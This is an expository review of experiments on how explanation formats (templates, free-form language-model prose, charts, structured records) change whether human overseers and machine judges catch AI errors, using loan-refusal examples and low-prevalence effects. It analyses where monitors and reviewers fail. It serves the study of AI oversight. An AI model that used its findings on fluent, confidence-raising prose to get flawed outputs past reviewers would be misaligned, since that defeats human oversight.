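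Slowing readers down can still be worthwhile if the method directs their attention to specific parts of the text, as highlighting does and a faint font can't. MIT Sloan describes an experiment with the consulting firm Accenture in which moderate friction, in the form of two kinds of highlighting, gave the best balance between accuracy and efficiency.

### Empty reasons

An explanation can also satisfy people because it has the form of a reason. The classic demonstration is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university library's copier and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large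 if they had more.

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to familiar patterns without thinking until a request requires some effort, and then start to consider the content of the reason.

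However, the groups were tiny. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the 33-point effect of the empty reason on small favours has a standard error of 14 points, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. The evidence that the effect depends on the size of the favour is weaker, because the difference in the effect between small and large favours is also 33 points but has a standard error of 19. Gelman also points out that popular accounts often leave out the large favours, and so turn a result about small favours into a general rule that any "because" will do.

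Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran similar experiments at copying machines and did not reproduce the result. People were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt really sick, so they evidently listened to the reason. Langer and colleagues answered that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is probably true, but it makes the theory hard to use unless one can predict when people will be mindful.

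A bank gives a similarly empty reason when it writes, "The application was refused because it did not meet our lending criteria." Both templated and free-form explanations can have this problem. A badly designed template would print the same sentence on every refusal, so somebody would eventually notice that it contains no real reason. A language model can write a whole paragraph with no more content and word it differently each time, which can make the problem harder to notice. Experimenters can test for it by including an explanation with no content, as some do when language models are the judges.

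### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also tend to think they understand how things work better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they measured it. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower than they had at the start. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals.

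One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how its parts produce the result, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues. For example, a loan officer who uses a prediction model every day knows what a score of 45% means for the applicant, and may feel that she also knows how the model arrived at it.

In Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, people discovered the gap in their understanding by trying to explain something themselves. An overseer normally reads an explanation she didn't write, and reading doesn't test her understanding in this way. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners who watch an explanation are especially prone to overestimate their understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could make this worse by supplying shallow explanations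 that people mistake for deep ones, though this is an argument, not an experimental result.

Templated explanations don't prevent the illusion of understanding. A loan officer who reads that two missed payments lowered the estimate by 22 points may feel that she understands the refusal. But she can't say what the estimate would have been with only one missed payment, because the attribution doesn't contain that information. Asking overseers such questions might reveal the gap in their understanding. The benefit may depend little on the particular case, since Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated topic also exposes the illusion.

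### What readability formulas compute

Since ease of reading seems to matter, developers may want to measure it. The best-known measure is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

> Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. Flesch called 60 to 70 standard and 80 to 90 easy. Here is a short template about the loan applicant, with the numbers written out so that the syllables are easy to count:

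> Missed payments lowered the estimate by twenty-two points. Loan amount lowered the estimate by nine points. Income raised the estimate by six points.

And a free-form version:

> She has a steady income, which counts in her favour. However, she missed two payments in the past year, and more debt would strain her finances. On balance, refusal is safer.

| | Template | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 3 | 3 |
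| Words | 23 | 33 |
| Syllables | 36 | 45 |
| Words per sentence | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Syllables per word | 1.57 | 1.36 |
| Flesch score | 66.6 | 80.3 |

The free text scores higher despite its longer sentences, mostly because the template uses the three-syllable word "estimate" three times. Replacing it with "score" raises the template to 88.7, above the free text. The result therefore depends on word choice and is weak evidence of how the two formats compare.

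The formula's score also doesn't depend on meaning. If the free text said that she missed "no" payments instead of "two", it would be false but still score 80.3. If the template's first sentence said that missed payments "raised" the estimate, its score would rise from 66.6 to 70.3, because "raised" has one syllable fewer than "lowered". Shuffling the words within each sentence wouldn't change the score. A developer who uses such a formula to choose between explanations is selecting for short words and short sentences, whether or not the explanations are true.

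### Longer answers from language models

The experiments most relevant to AI oversight are in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 301 people answers that language models had given to exam and trivia questions. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. To measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

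People scored 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the probabilities contained useful information about the models' likely errors that the explanations didn't convey.

In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in both right and wrong answers when these came with a short explanation than with no reasons, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations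 and 0.57 with no reasons.

How sure the explanation sounded also had a strong effect, and this one could be useful. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. In those cases, people distinguished right from wrong answers better than with ordinary explanations. Their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, probably because most people didn't know enough to find a better answer. A template could match wording to confidence in the same way, with code choosing between three fixed phrases according to the computed probability.

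The models in these experiments (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old. Current models get far more of these questions right, so a reader's high confidence would be justified more often. But length would presumably still make their wrong answers more convincing.

### What this predicts for templates and free text

If the results carry over to AI oversight, a long and fluent free-form explanation should make overseers accept more advice, both good and bad. They would correctly switch more often and correctly resist less often, so they would behave more like Ana than Tom. A short template should have the opposite effect. Neither change would make them better at telling good advice from bad, and which does less harm would depend on how often the AI is right and how serious its mistakes are. Designers would also have no reason to expect a template's stiff or dull wording to make people more careful.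 If a model filled in a form with a word limit, the limit would remove the effect of length but not the effect of fluent wording.

It's much less clear that trained overseers would respond this way. Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers, and many were judging things they knew little about. When participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments rejected a model's answer to an exam question, their own choice was right only 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. People who know little about a subject have little to judge an explanation by except how it reads, whereas a loan officer can check the payment record. Oppenheimer also warns that experts may find jargon easy to read and may take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider, so plain wording could make an explanation less convincing to them.

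However, nobody in these experiments had to read explanations all day for a job. An experienced officer may read the first refusal of the morning closely but, by the hundredth, approve any refusal that comes with something resembling a reason. Langer's theory would predict this, since a routine approval takes as little effort as a small favour, but her data are too weak to show that it happens.

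## Direct comparisons of templates, structured data and generated prose

The psychology experiments suggest that fluent prose will make people accept more advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. Several researchers have since compared generated prose with templates, charts or tables. In two of the comparisons below, researchers recorded what people did when the AI's advice was wrong. In the others, they asked people for ratings or used language models as readers.

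### Ratings of templated and generated answers

The comparison by Feustel and colleagues comes closest to changing only the format. A language model rewrote a chat system's templated answers using the same underlying explanations. The comparison covered 20 moments from real dialogues, five for each of four kinds of explanation: SHAP attributions, counterfactuals (changes to the person's details that would have reversed the prediction), similar cases, and background knowledge, for example about glucose testing.

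Nine AI experts and 11 lay people rated both answers from 1 to 5. Their instructions were to count anything beyond the supplied material as incorrect, however plausible it sounded.

| Rating | Experts, template | Experts, generated | Lay raters, template | Lay raters, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
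| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Experts and lay raters both found the generated answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. Experts rated the templates as more factually correct, while the small difference among lay raters was not significant (p = 0.42). Both groups mostly preferred the generated answers, and lay raters did so even for SHAP explanations, where the generated answers had the most factual problems. People who explained their preference often mentioned fluency, tone and clarity.

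On SHAP explanations, the experts gave the templates 4.55 for factual correctness and the generated answers 2.35. On background knowledge, which the language model received as ordinary text, the two formats scored about the same (4.52 and 4.60). Without the SHAP dialogues, the overall gap in the experts' ratings would narrow from 0.72 points to 0.44.

Feustel and colleagues trace many of the SHAP errors to a graph. A SHAP chart normally shows a positive bar when an input raises the model's output. If the output is a person's risk of diabetes, a positive bar is bad news, which can confuse lay users. The designers therefore flipped the axis where necessary, so that positive bars pointed towards a good outcome. The prompt specified which way the bars ran, but the language model sometimes used a default assumption instead, such as that blue bars are negative. Its answer could then present a helpful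 input as harmful, or the reverse.

A programmer who flips an axis has to correct a template's wording only once, but a language model has to apply the change in every answer. Developers could avoid the error by stating each input's direction in words or by using a model that can see the graph. The score of 2.35 therefore reflects one prompt and one older model more than it reflects what generated prose can achieve.

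The ratings of factual correctness are also unreliable. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among lay people, even though the calculation used only the three people in each group who agreed most. Experts agreed somewhat more on the SHAP answers (0.30). Only three experts and four lay people rated all 20 dialogues, and the significance tests treated repeated ratings from one person as if they came from different people. Some of the templates were technical and clumsy, so raters may have preferred the generated text partly because it was better written.

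Even reliable ratings would not show how many errors people catch, because nobody in this experiment had to approve a loan or reject a diabetes prediction.

### Reported understanding and trust

Some researchers have found benefits from adding prose. Martens and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values and counterfactuals into short narratives. Feustel and colleagues report that people, especially lay users, were more satisfied with these narratives than with the standard explanations. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, list the outcomes as how convincing the narratives were, how likely people were to use them, and people's speed and confidence. None of these outcomes shows whether narratives help people catch errors.

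In a preregistered experiment, Truss and colleagues showed 128 people seven charts that explained AI predictions on subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and defective circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once beside an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The comparison gave equal weight to people who saw the charts alone first and people who saw the explained versions first.

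With the added text, people's agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Their trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Reported understanding improved for all seven charts, and most for the two that people found hardest without the text. People who rarely used explanation tools gained more than regular users. An earlier run with 63 other people and an older model produced similar gains, so the effect on what people report looks reliable.

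However, the experiment added text to a chart, so it doesn't show that prose works better than a template. The text was also closer to a form filled in by a model than to a free-form explanation, because the prompt required six parts, from the AI's purpose to the practical implication.

The text sometimes gave people a further reason to trust the AI. The text about circuit boards mentioned an earlier experiment in which heatmaps raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. The prompt asked the language model to include such improvements when available. People who saw only the chart did not get this information, and a template containing the same sentence might have raised trust just as much.

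Almost all of the gain in trust was statistically associated with the gain in reported understanding. Truss and colleagues offer two interpretations: the text may have helped people understand the charts, or a logical-sounding explanation may have given them an illusion of understanding. The study had no comprehension test, so its data can't distinguish between the two. People spent only about 5% longer on a page with the text, a difference that could be due to chance, although the circuit-board explanation alone is nearly 200 words long. The text may have helped them read the chart faster, or they may have skimmed the text.

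The experiment also did not ask people to separate good predictions from bad ones, so it can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

### Responses to wrong advice

He and colleagues measured decisions as well as attitudes. They had 306 people judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other four could also consult explanations from the same five methods, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a tool for changing an applicant's details to see what the AI would predict.

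Of these four groups, one viewed the explanations in a dashboard with tabs, and another used a rule-based chat assistant with buttons and prepared messages. A third used a version of that assistant that steered people back to the factors behind their first decision. The last group typed questions to a GPT-4 assistant, which chose a suitable explanation method and generated prose to explain the result.

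| What people used | Correct switching | Correct resistance | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 min |
| Rule-based assistant | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 min |
| Rule-based assistant with steering | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 min |
| Language-model assistant | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 min |

All four explanation formats significantly reduced correct resistance compared with advice alone. When the AI advised against a correct first answer, people with the language-model assistant kept that answer in 11% of cases, significantly less often than the 29% with the dashboard. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring it alone would have hidden the problem, as it did for Ana and Tom.

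The closest comparison between templated and free-form wording is between the two chat assistants. Correct resistance was 0.23 with the rule-based assistant and 0.11 with the language model, and correct switching was 0.60 and 0.48. He and colleagues reported neither difference as significant, though a rough calculation from their standard deviations puts the gap in correct resistance at about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. These figures are no evidence that the language model made people more discerning.

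The language-model condition was a follow-up that was not in the preregistration, the plan researchers file before collecting data, so it deserves less weight than a test they had committed to in advance. Because the AI was right on seven of the ten cases, each person had only three chances to resist wrong advice, and fewer if their own first answer was also wrong. The two assistants differed in interactivity as well as wording.

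People who used the language model also understood the AI's decisions less well. He and colleagues asked participants which three features of an application mattered most, and compared their answers with the SHAP ranking. The language-model group's answers matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the dashboard group or either rule-based group. The language-model group also spent the longest on the task, although some of that time may have been spent typing questions and waiting for replies.

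He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth. That would fit participants' poor understanding and high reliance, but the researchers did not test for it. Higher trust is not an obvious explanation either, because the language-model group tended to score slightly lower on the trust questionnaires than the other groups with explanations, though not significantly. People may have found it easier to accept the assistant's conclusion than to work out which features supported it.

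### Text and charts with the same information

If people rely more on a language model's explanations, the reason could be that the explanations are text, regardless of who or what wrote them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) compared text with graphics. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw advice from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. The explanations showed how much each piece of data influenced the AI's advice, using highlights on the student's data, a bar chart or a longer text.

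The analysis covers 283 people. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they switched 43% of the time. Text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 compared with no explanation, and bar charts multiplied them by 4.9. Highlighting had no significant effect. Multiplying the odds by 6.5 would raise a 30% chance of switching to 74%.

The results differed between people with and without AI experience. Those without it were very easy to persuade with text. They switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right, and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong and their own answer had been right (a correct resistance of only 26.7%). The text did almost nothing to help them tell good advice from bad.

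People with AI experience handled text better than bar charts. With text, they switched to correct advice 51.1% of the time and to wrong advice 36.9% of the time. With bar charts, the rates were 53.0% for correct advice and 59.0% for wrong advice. Replacing text with a chart might therefore make experienced staff less careful.

These figures come from an exploratory analysis. Spillner and colleagues found that experience with AI significantly weakened the effect of text on switching, but they described the further breakdown into right and wrong advice without testing it. Comparing text with no explanation is also a problem because the groups took part in different rounds. The no-explanation and highlighting groups were in the first round, with AI advice that the researchers had scripted. The text and bar-chart groups were in the second, with advice from a real prediction model, so comparing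 text with bar charts is fairer.

The text described feature importances, which a program could also do by filling in a template. The experiment therefore suggests that text can be persuasive even when it isn't free-form. A bank that used a long template could have the same problem.

Spillner and colleagues also found that many people barely read the explanations. In one task, an instruction hidden in the explanation told participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% did not follow it. This was the easiest task, and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on. Across all tasks, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

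When an overseer and the AI independently make the same mistake, the explanation might be the only thing on the screen that could reveal it. But the overseer has a reason to skip the explanation, because they already agree with the AI. A better format won't help in these cases unless something also makes people read the explanation.

### Language models as readers of added prose

Language models cost much less than human participants, and researchers often use them as stand-in readers. All the results in this part come from language models reading explanations, so none of them measures how well people catch errors.

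Lukassen and colleagues tested explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity consumption. Two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and also served as the readers. In each of five tasks, they compared readers who had only structured data, such as the inputs and SHAP values, with readers who also had prose. Because both groups had the data, the tasks test whether adding prose helps, not whether prose can replace the data.

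| Task for the language model | Correct without prose | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, in the test with mismatched text | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Learn from five earlier cases, then judge a new one | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a forecast based on unusual inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

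Only the last difference is statistically significant. The first two rows compare much the same information, yet prose seems to hurt slightly in one and help slightly in the other, so such small differences are weak evidence. A real benefit is still possible in the fourth row because its estimate is very uncertain.

The second task was a version of the empty-reason experiment at the copying machine. Some readers got the explanation for the forecast in front of them, while others got one that had content but was written for a different week's forecast. Readers with the mismatched explanation were right 45.8% of the time, about the same as those with the correct explanation or none.

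Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without prose, 3.95 with the correct explanation and 3.90 with the mismatched one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever its content. The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive, because the rise was significant with correct text (p = 0.002) but not quite significant with mismatched text (p = 0.051).

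In the test with unusual inputs, the researchers altered the household's past consumption so that it looked too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The prediction model then made forecasts from these false figures, and the language models explained the forecasts. The readers flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without the prose explanations and 15% with them. The explanations accurately described the SHAP values but presented the strange inputs as if they made sense.

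Prose also reduced false alarms on normal forecasts, from 5.0% to 1.7%. The readers' d′, a standard measure of how well someone separates two kinds of case, comes out at about 1.1 both with and without prose. By that measure, their ability to tell the two kinds of forecast apart barely changed, but they became more willing to call any forecast reliable. That willingness is still a serious loss for an overseer whose main job is to stop bad outputs.

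A template that reported the same SHAP values could reassure readers just as much, but the experiment had no templated condition to test this. A designer could add a separate warning when an input falls outside its normal range. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing such a warning before the explanation, where fluent prose can't make it seem less serious.

Oshchepkov and Tommasel, in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, compared templated explanations of film and music recommendations with explanations written by a language model. They had GPT-4.1-mini score the explanations for how persuasive, transparent, satisfying and accurate they were. One of their three recommendation systems ignored the user's tastes and suggested popular items. For its music recommendations, the template averaged 1.93 out of 5, while explanations written by a language model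 that knew the user's tastes averaged between 4.05 and 4.18.

The language model linked popular songs to the user's tastes, although the recommendation system had not used those tastes. The judge scored the generated text higher for accuracy because its instructions defined accuracy as consistency with the user's known preferences. A template that called the song popular gave the real reason but got a low score. An overseer who trusted these scores would choose the less faithful explanation.

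### Forms that a program can check

When a language model fills in a form, it still writes the contents, but the fixed fields can make them much easier to check. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) tried this with explanations of software security flaws.

In one example, a program releases a piece of memory and then tries to use it again. A language model correctly reported this type of flaw but identified the wrong line as the cause, because it relied on an out-of-date comment which suggested that an earlier function released the memory. That function only removed an entry from an index. A second language model read the first model's free-form explanation and missed the mistake. A programmer who followed the explanation could have repaired the wrong part of the program.

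The researchers' system, VERA, makes the language model fill in a structured record instead. The record lists the relevant variables and operations, the state of memory after each step, and the final verdict. Ordinary code compares many of the entries with the program and checks whether the verdict follows from them. Another language model handles questions that need interpretation, such as whether the reasoning relies on an unsupported assumption.

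Language models that judged the free-form explanations as a whole missed 86.8% of the cases in which VERA's code-based checks found an error. This figure depends on VERA's findings being correct. The free-form explanations and structured records were also written separately, so a mistake in one may not have appeared in the other. When the judges were given a list of error types to look for, they tended to flag too much. For example, they reported skipped steps in 76% to 97% of explanations, compared with VERA's 26%.

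In a better controlled test, Hu and colleagues planted known errors in structured records and gave the same records to VERA and to three language models. VERA's code caught every planted contradiction in a verdict and every incorrect change in the state of the memory, with false-alarm rates of at most 5%. The language models varied widely. On incorrect state changes, GPT-4.1 caught between none and half, depending on the type of flaw, while a Mistral model caught them all.

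The Mistral model caught at least 94% of skipped steps with almost no false alarms, while code caught only 59% to 71%. But the model raised many more false alarms on some other checks. It might be sensible to use code for exact comparisons and a language model where code is known to miss things.

The structure exposed errors but did not prevent them. Records with correct verdicts had about as many flaws as records with incorrect ones. The verdict failed VERA's check against the reasoning in 64% of records with correct verdicts and 59% of those with incorrect verdicts. An overseer who looked only at the verdict would miss these problems.

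The comparison between checkers involved no human readers. In a separate review, two security experts found unverifiable claims in 19% to 34% of free-form explanations from four language models. But nobody timed people with both formats or counted the errors they found. The direct evidence therefore favours structured records for automatic checking, and doesn't show whether people would also check them better.

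### Why machine readers may not predict human ones

A language model can read a table of SHAP values as easily as a paragraph. Lukassen and colleagues point out that, for the model, prose that repeats the table is mostly a paraphrase. A loan officer who doesn't know how to read the table may get much more from the same paragraph. In the chart experiment by Truss and colleagues, inexperienced users reported larger gains in understanding, which fits this possibility but doesn't prove that they understood better.

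Lukassen and colleagues also think it plausible that fluent writing sways people more easily than it swayed their machine readers, so prose could do people more harm. They cite research in which language models matched human ratings of broad qualities but did less well on numerical checks and specialist knowledge. Their own tasks depend on those skills, so when a machine reader did not benefit from an explanation, the reason may be that it was weak at the task.

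A language model processes the whole explanation every time, whereas most people in the student-dropout experiment missed an instruction hidden in one. People can also look beyond the explanation, for example by phoning the applicant, but the models in these tests had only their prompts.

Language models used as readers may also be biased, since they tend to favour text from their own model family. Lukassen and colleagues had each of their two models read explanations written by both models, which helps to balance out this bias. In the recommendation study, GPT-4.1-mini judged both the templates and explanations it had written. Some of its preference for generated text could therefore be a preference for its own style, which a human reader would have no reason to share.

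## Experiments in finding errors in a model's reasoning and actions

In two experiments, researchers planted errors in a language model's step-by-step reasoning and tested whether people could find them. Structured displays worked better than plain text in one experiment, but in the other, people located errors best and raised the fewest false alarms with plain text.

### School mathematics in four displays

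In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Runtao Zhou and colleagues asked 125 undergraduates to check worked solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions, all in one of four formats. They marked each one as correct or incorrect, and named the faulty step if they thought there was one. One format was plain text in paragraphs. The other three were interactive: text that appeared one step at a time, pseudo-code (a simplified programming language), and a graph whose lines connected each number to the result it produced.

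The interactive formats also placed the problem beside the solution, summarized the problem's key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. In the loan example, the income of $52,000 would have the same colour in the application, in the summary and in the step that divides the loan by it. A reader could then spot a miscopied figure without searching for the original.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
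|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. None was significantly faster.

The first column is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each student judged were wrong. A student who marked everything as incorrect would have scored 90%, which is better than any group's average. A display could therefore raise the score just by making people more suspicious. Students with the graph made about 1.4 mistakes each, and up to one of those could have been a false alarm, since only one solution was correct. Students judged about 31 correct solutions in each format, which is too few to estimate the false-alarm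 rate precisely.

The localization scores are more convincing. The solutions had four to seven steps, so people couldn't have scored 85.2% through suspicion and guesswork. The graph probably helped people find errors, though it may also have caused some false alarms.

Zhou and colleagues defend the imbalance by saying that they wanted every student to see nine types of error, and that matching these with nine correct solutions would have made the session tiring. They could instead have shown each student five wrong and five correct solutions and rotated the error types between students.

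The paper gives the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, localization and time. Three different measures would hardly ever produce identical values, so some of these are probably mistakes. The main finding is based on separate comparisons of each interactive format with plain text, and those results do differ between measures.

A language model wrote the contents in all four formats, and even the plain text followed a fixed layout, so the experiment doesn't compare a template with free-form text. The interactive formats also changed so many things at once that nobody can tell whether the graph, the colours or the summary of key numbers had the most effect.

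Other researchers have built similar displays but have mostly reported what users thought of them. In *ReTrace* (2025), participants said that visualized reasoning took less mental effort to follow than raw text and exposed redundant steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) used two case studies and 16 interviews to evaluate a display that combines automatic error detection with diagrams. As with the meal photographs, people's opinions of a display are weak evidence that it helps them catch errors.

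### Plain reasoning against five alternatives

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) kept the display the same and changed how the language model reasoned. They had GPT-5 work through maths problems, factual questions and logic puzzles under six sets of instructions. They used only problems it solved correctly every time, then planted a single error in some of the solutions.

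Fifty people recruited from university courses each checked one problem in each of the six formats, some with an error and some without. They could choose the faulty step, "No error" or "I cannot determine".

| Format | Noticed an error | Chose the right step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
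| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| A plan, then a solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| A series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Template-based reasoning | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

The middle column covers only people who picked a step, so it leaves out those who missed the error or couldn't say where it was. People noticed errors almost equally often in every format, but how often they could then find the faulty step varied by format.

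The "templates" in the template-based format are general outlines for solving types of maths problem. The format uses a method called Buffer of Thoughts, which starts with a library of 21 outlines. One outline, for problems about concentration, gives the formula (solute ÷ solution × 100%) and a strategy for using it. The method retrieves an outline for a similar type of problem, and the language model follows it to write a solution. The reader sees both the outline and the solution.

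This kind of template guides the model's reasoning, but the model still supplies the wording and the figures, so the template's poor result is not evidence against templates that a program fills in.

The groups are also very small. If each judgement is treated as independent, the 95% interval for localization is about 78% to 99% for plain reasoning and 33% to 71% for template-based reasoning. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real for these materials. The intervals for false alarms are 2% to 24% and 7% to 37%, so the two extra false alarms in the template-based format could easily be chance.

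Lim and colleagues also planted errors in the maths and logic problems in all six formats, but in the factual questions only for template-based reasoning and the series of smaller questions. The factual questions came with an average of 156 words to read, compared with 40 for the maths problems. Some of the errors in template-based reasoning may therefore have been harder to locate regardless of format.

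The uneven placing can't be the whole explanation, though. The series of smaller questions had the same disadvantage, and people still chose the right step 90.5% of the time. The plan followed by a solution had no errors in factual questions and scored only 57.1%.

People's preferences again did not match their performance. The plan followed by a solution was the most popular format, with 13 of 50 votes. Thirteen people said the series of smaller questions made errors easiest to locate, compared with 10 for plain reasoning. But the series of smaller questions also had the most false alarms, although the small numbers make that ranking uncertain.

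### What the rates would mean for 1,000 outputs

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. If localization counts as the catch rate, the figures for plain reasoning give

> errors caught = 50 × 0.955 ≈ 48
>
> false alarms = 950 × 0.077 ≈ 73

With template-based reasoning, the overseer would catch 50 × 0.522 ≈ 26 errors and raise 950 × 0.174 ≈ 165 false alarms. About 40% of the overseer's objections would be justified with plain reasoning, compared with 14% with template-based reasoning. If each false alarm took ten minutes to clear up, the overseer would spend about 12 hours on them with plain reasoning and 27 hours with template-based reasoning.

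This calculation simplifies a lot. It leaves out people who missed the error or couldn't choose a step, and it counts an objection to the wrong step as a miss. Other definitions of a catch give different results:

| What counts as catching an error | Plain reasoning | Template-based reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right step, among people who chose one | 48 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Choosing the right step, among everyone shown an error | 44 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
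| Noticing that something is wrong | 46 of 50 | 48 of 50 |

In the last row, template-based reasoning does slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The right definition depends on what the overseer does next. A loan officer who only has to hold a doubtful refusal for a colleague needs to notice that something is wrong. If she has to correct it herself, objecting to the wrong step could lead her to change a correct figure and leave the mistake in place.

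The false-alarm figures are even less certain than the figures for errors caught. The intervals given earlier correspond to roughly 20 to 230 false alarms for plain reasoning and 65 to 355 for template-based reasoning. The example also assumes that the overseer is as careful with the last output as with the first, and that people behave the same way when 5% of outputs are wrong as when about half are.

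### When errors are rare

That last assumption is doubtful. Researchers have found that people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, for example when searching luggage for weapons. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%. This happens mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target. Their ability to tell targets from other items changes much less, so they usually raise fewer false alarms too. If the same happens with AI outputs, both the 48 catches and the 73 false alarms in the example are too high.

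The effect can be large. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. A majority vote among seven students did no better and appeared to miss even more, because voting amplifies a mistake that most people make. A bank that added more reviewers could have the same problem if they all tended to approve.

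Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible. Feedback may matter more than training. Caruso and colleagues describe several tasks in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only when told after each answer whether they were right. An overseer who seldom learns which approvals were mistaken might be less affected. But the students who missed half the cancerous cells had no such feedback in the main part of the experiment, though they knew in advance how rare the cells were.

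One remedy is to make errors seem less rare. In a separate field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues mixed images with known answers into the work and gave people feedback on them. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the real work throughout, but people missed fewer of them when their share of the known images was raised from 20% to 50%. A bank could add refusals with known mistakes to an officer's queue, though it would need to watch for extra false alarms.

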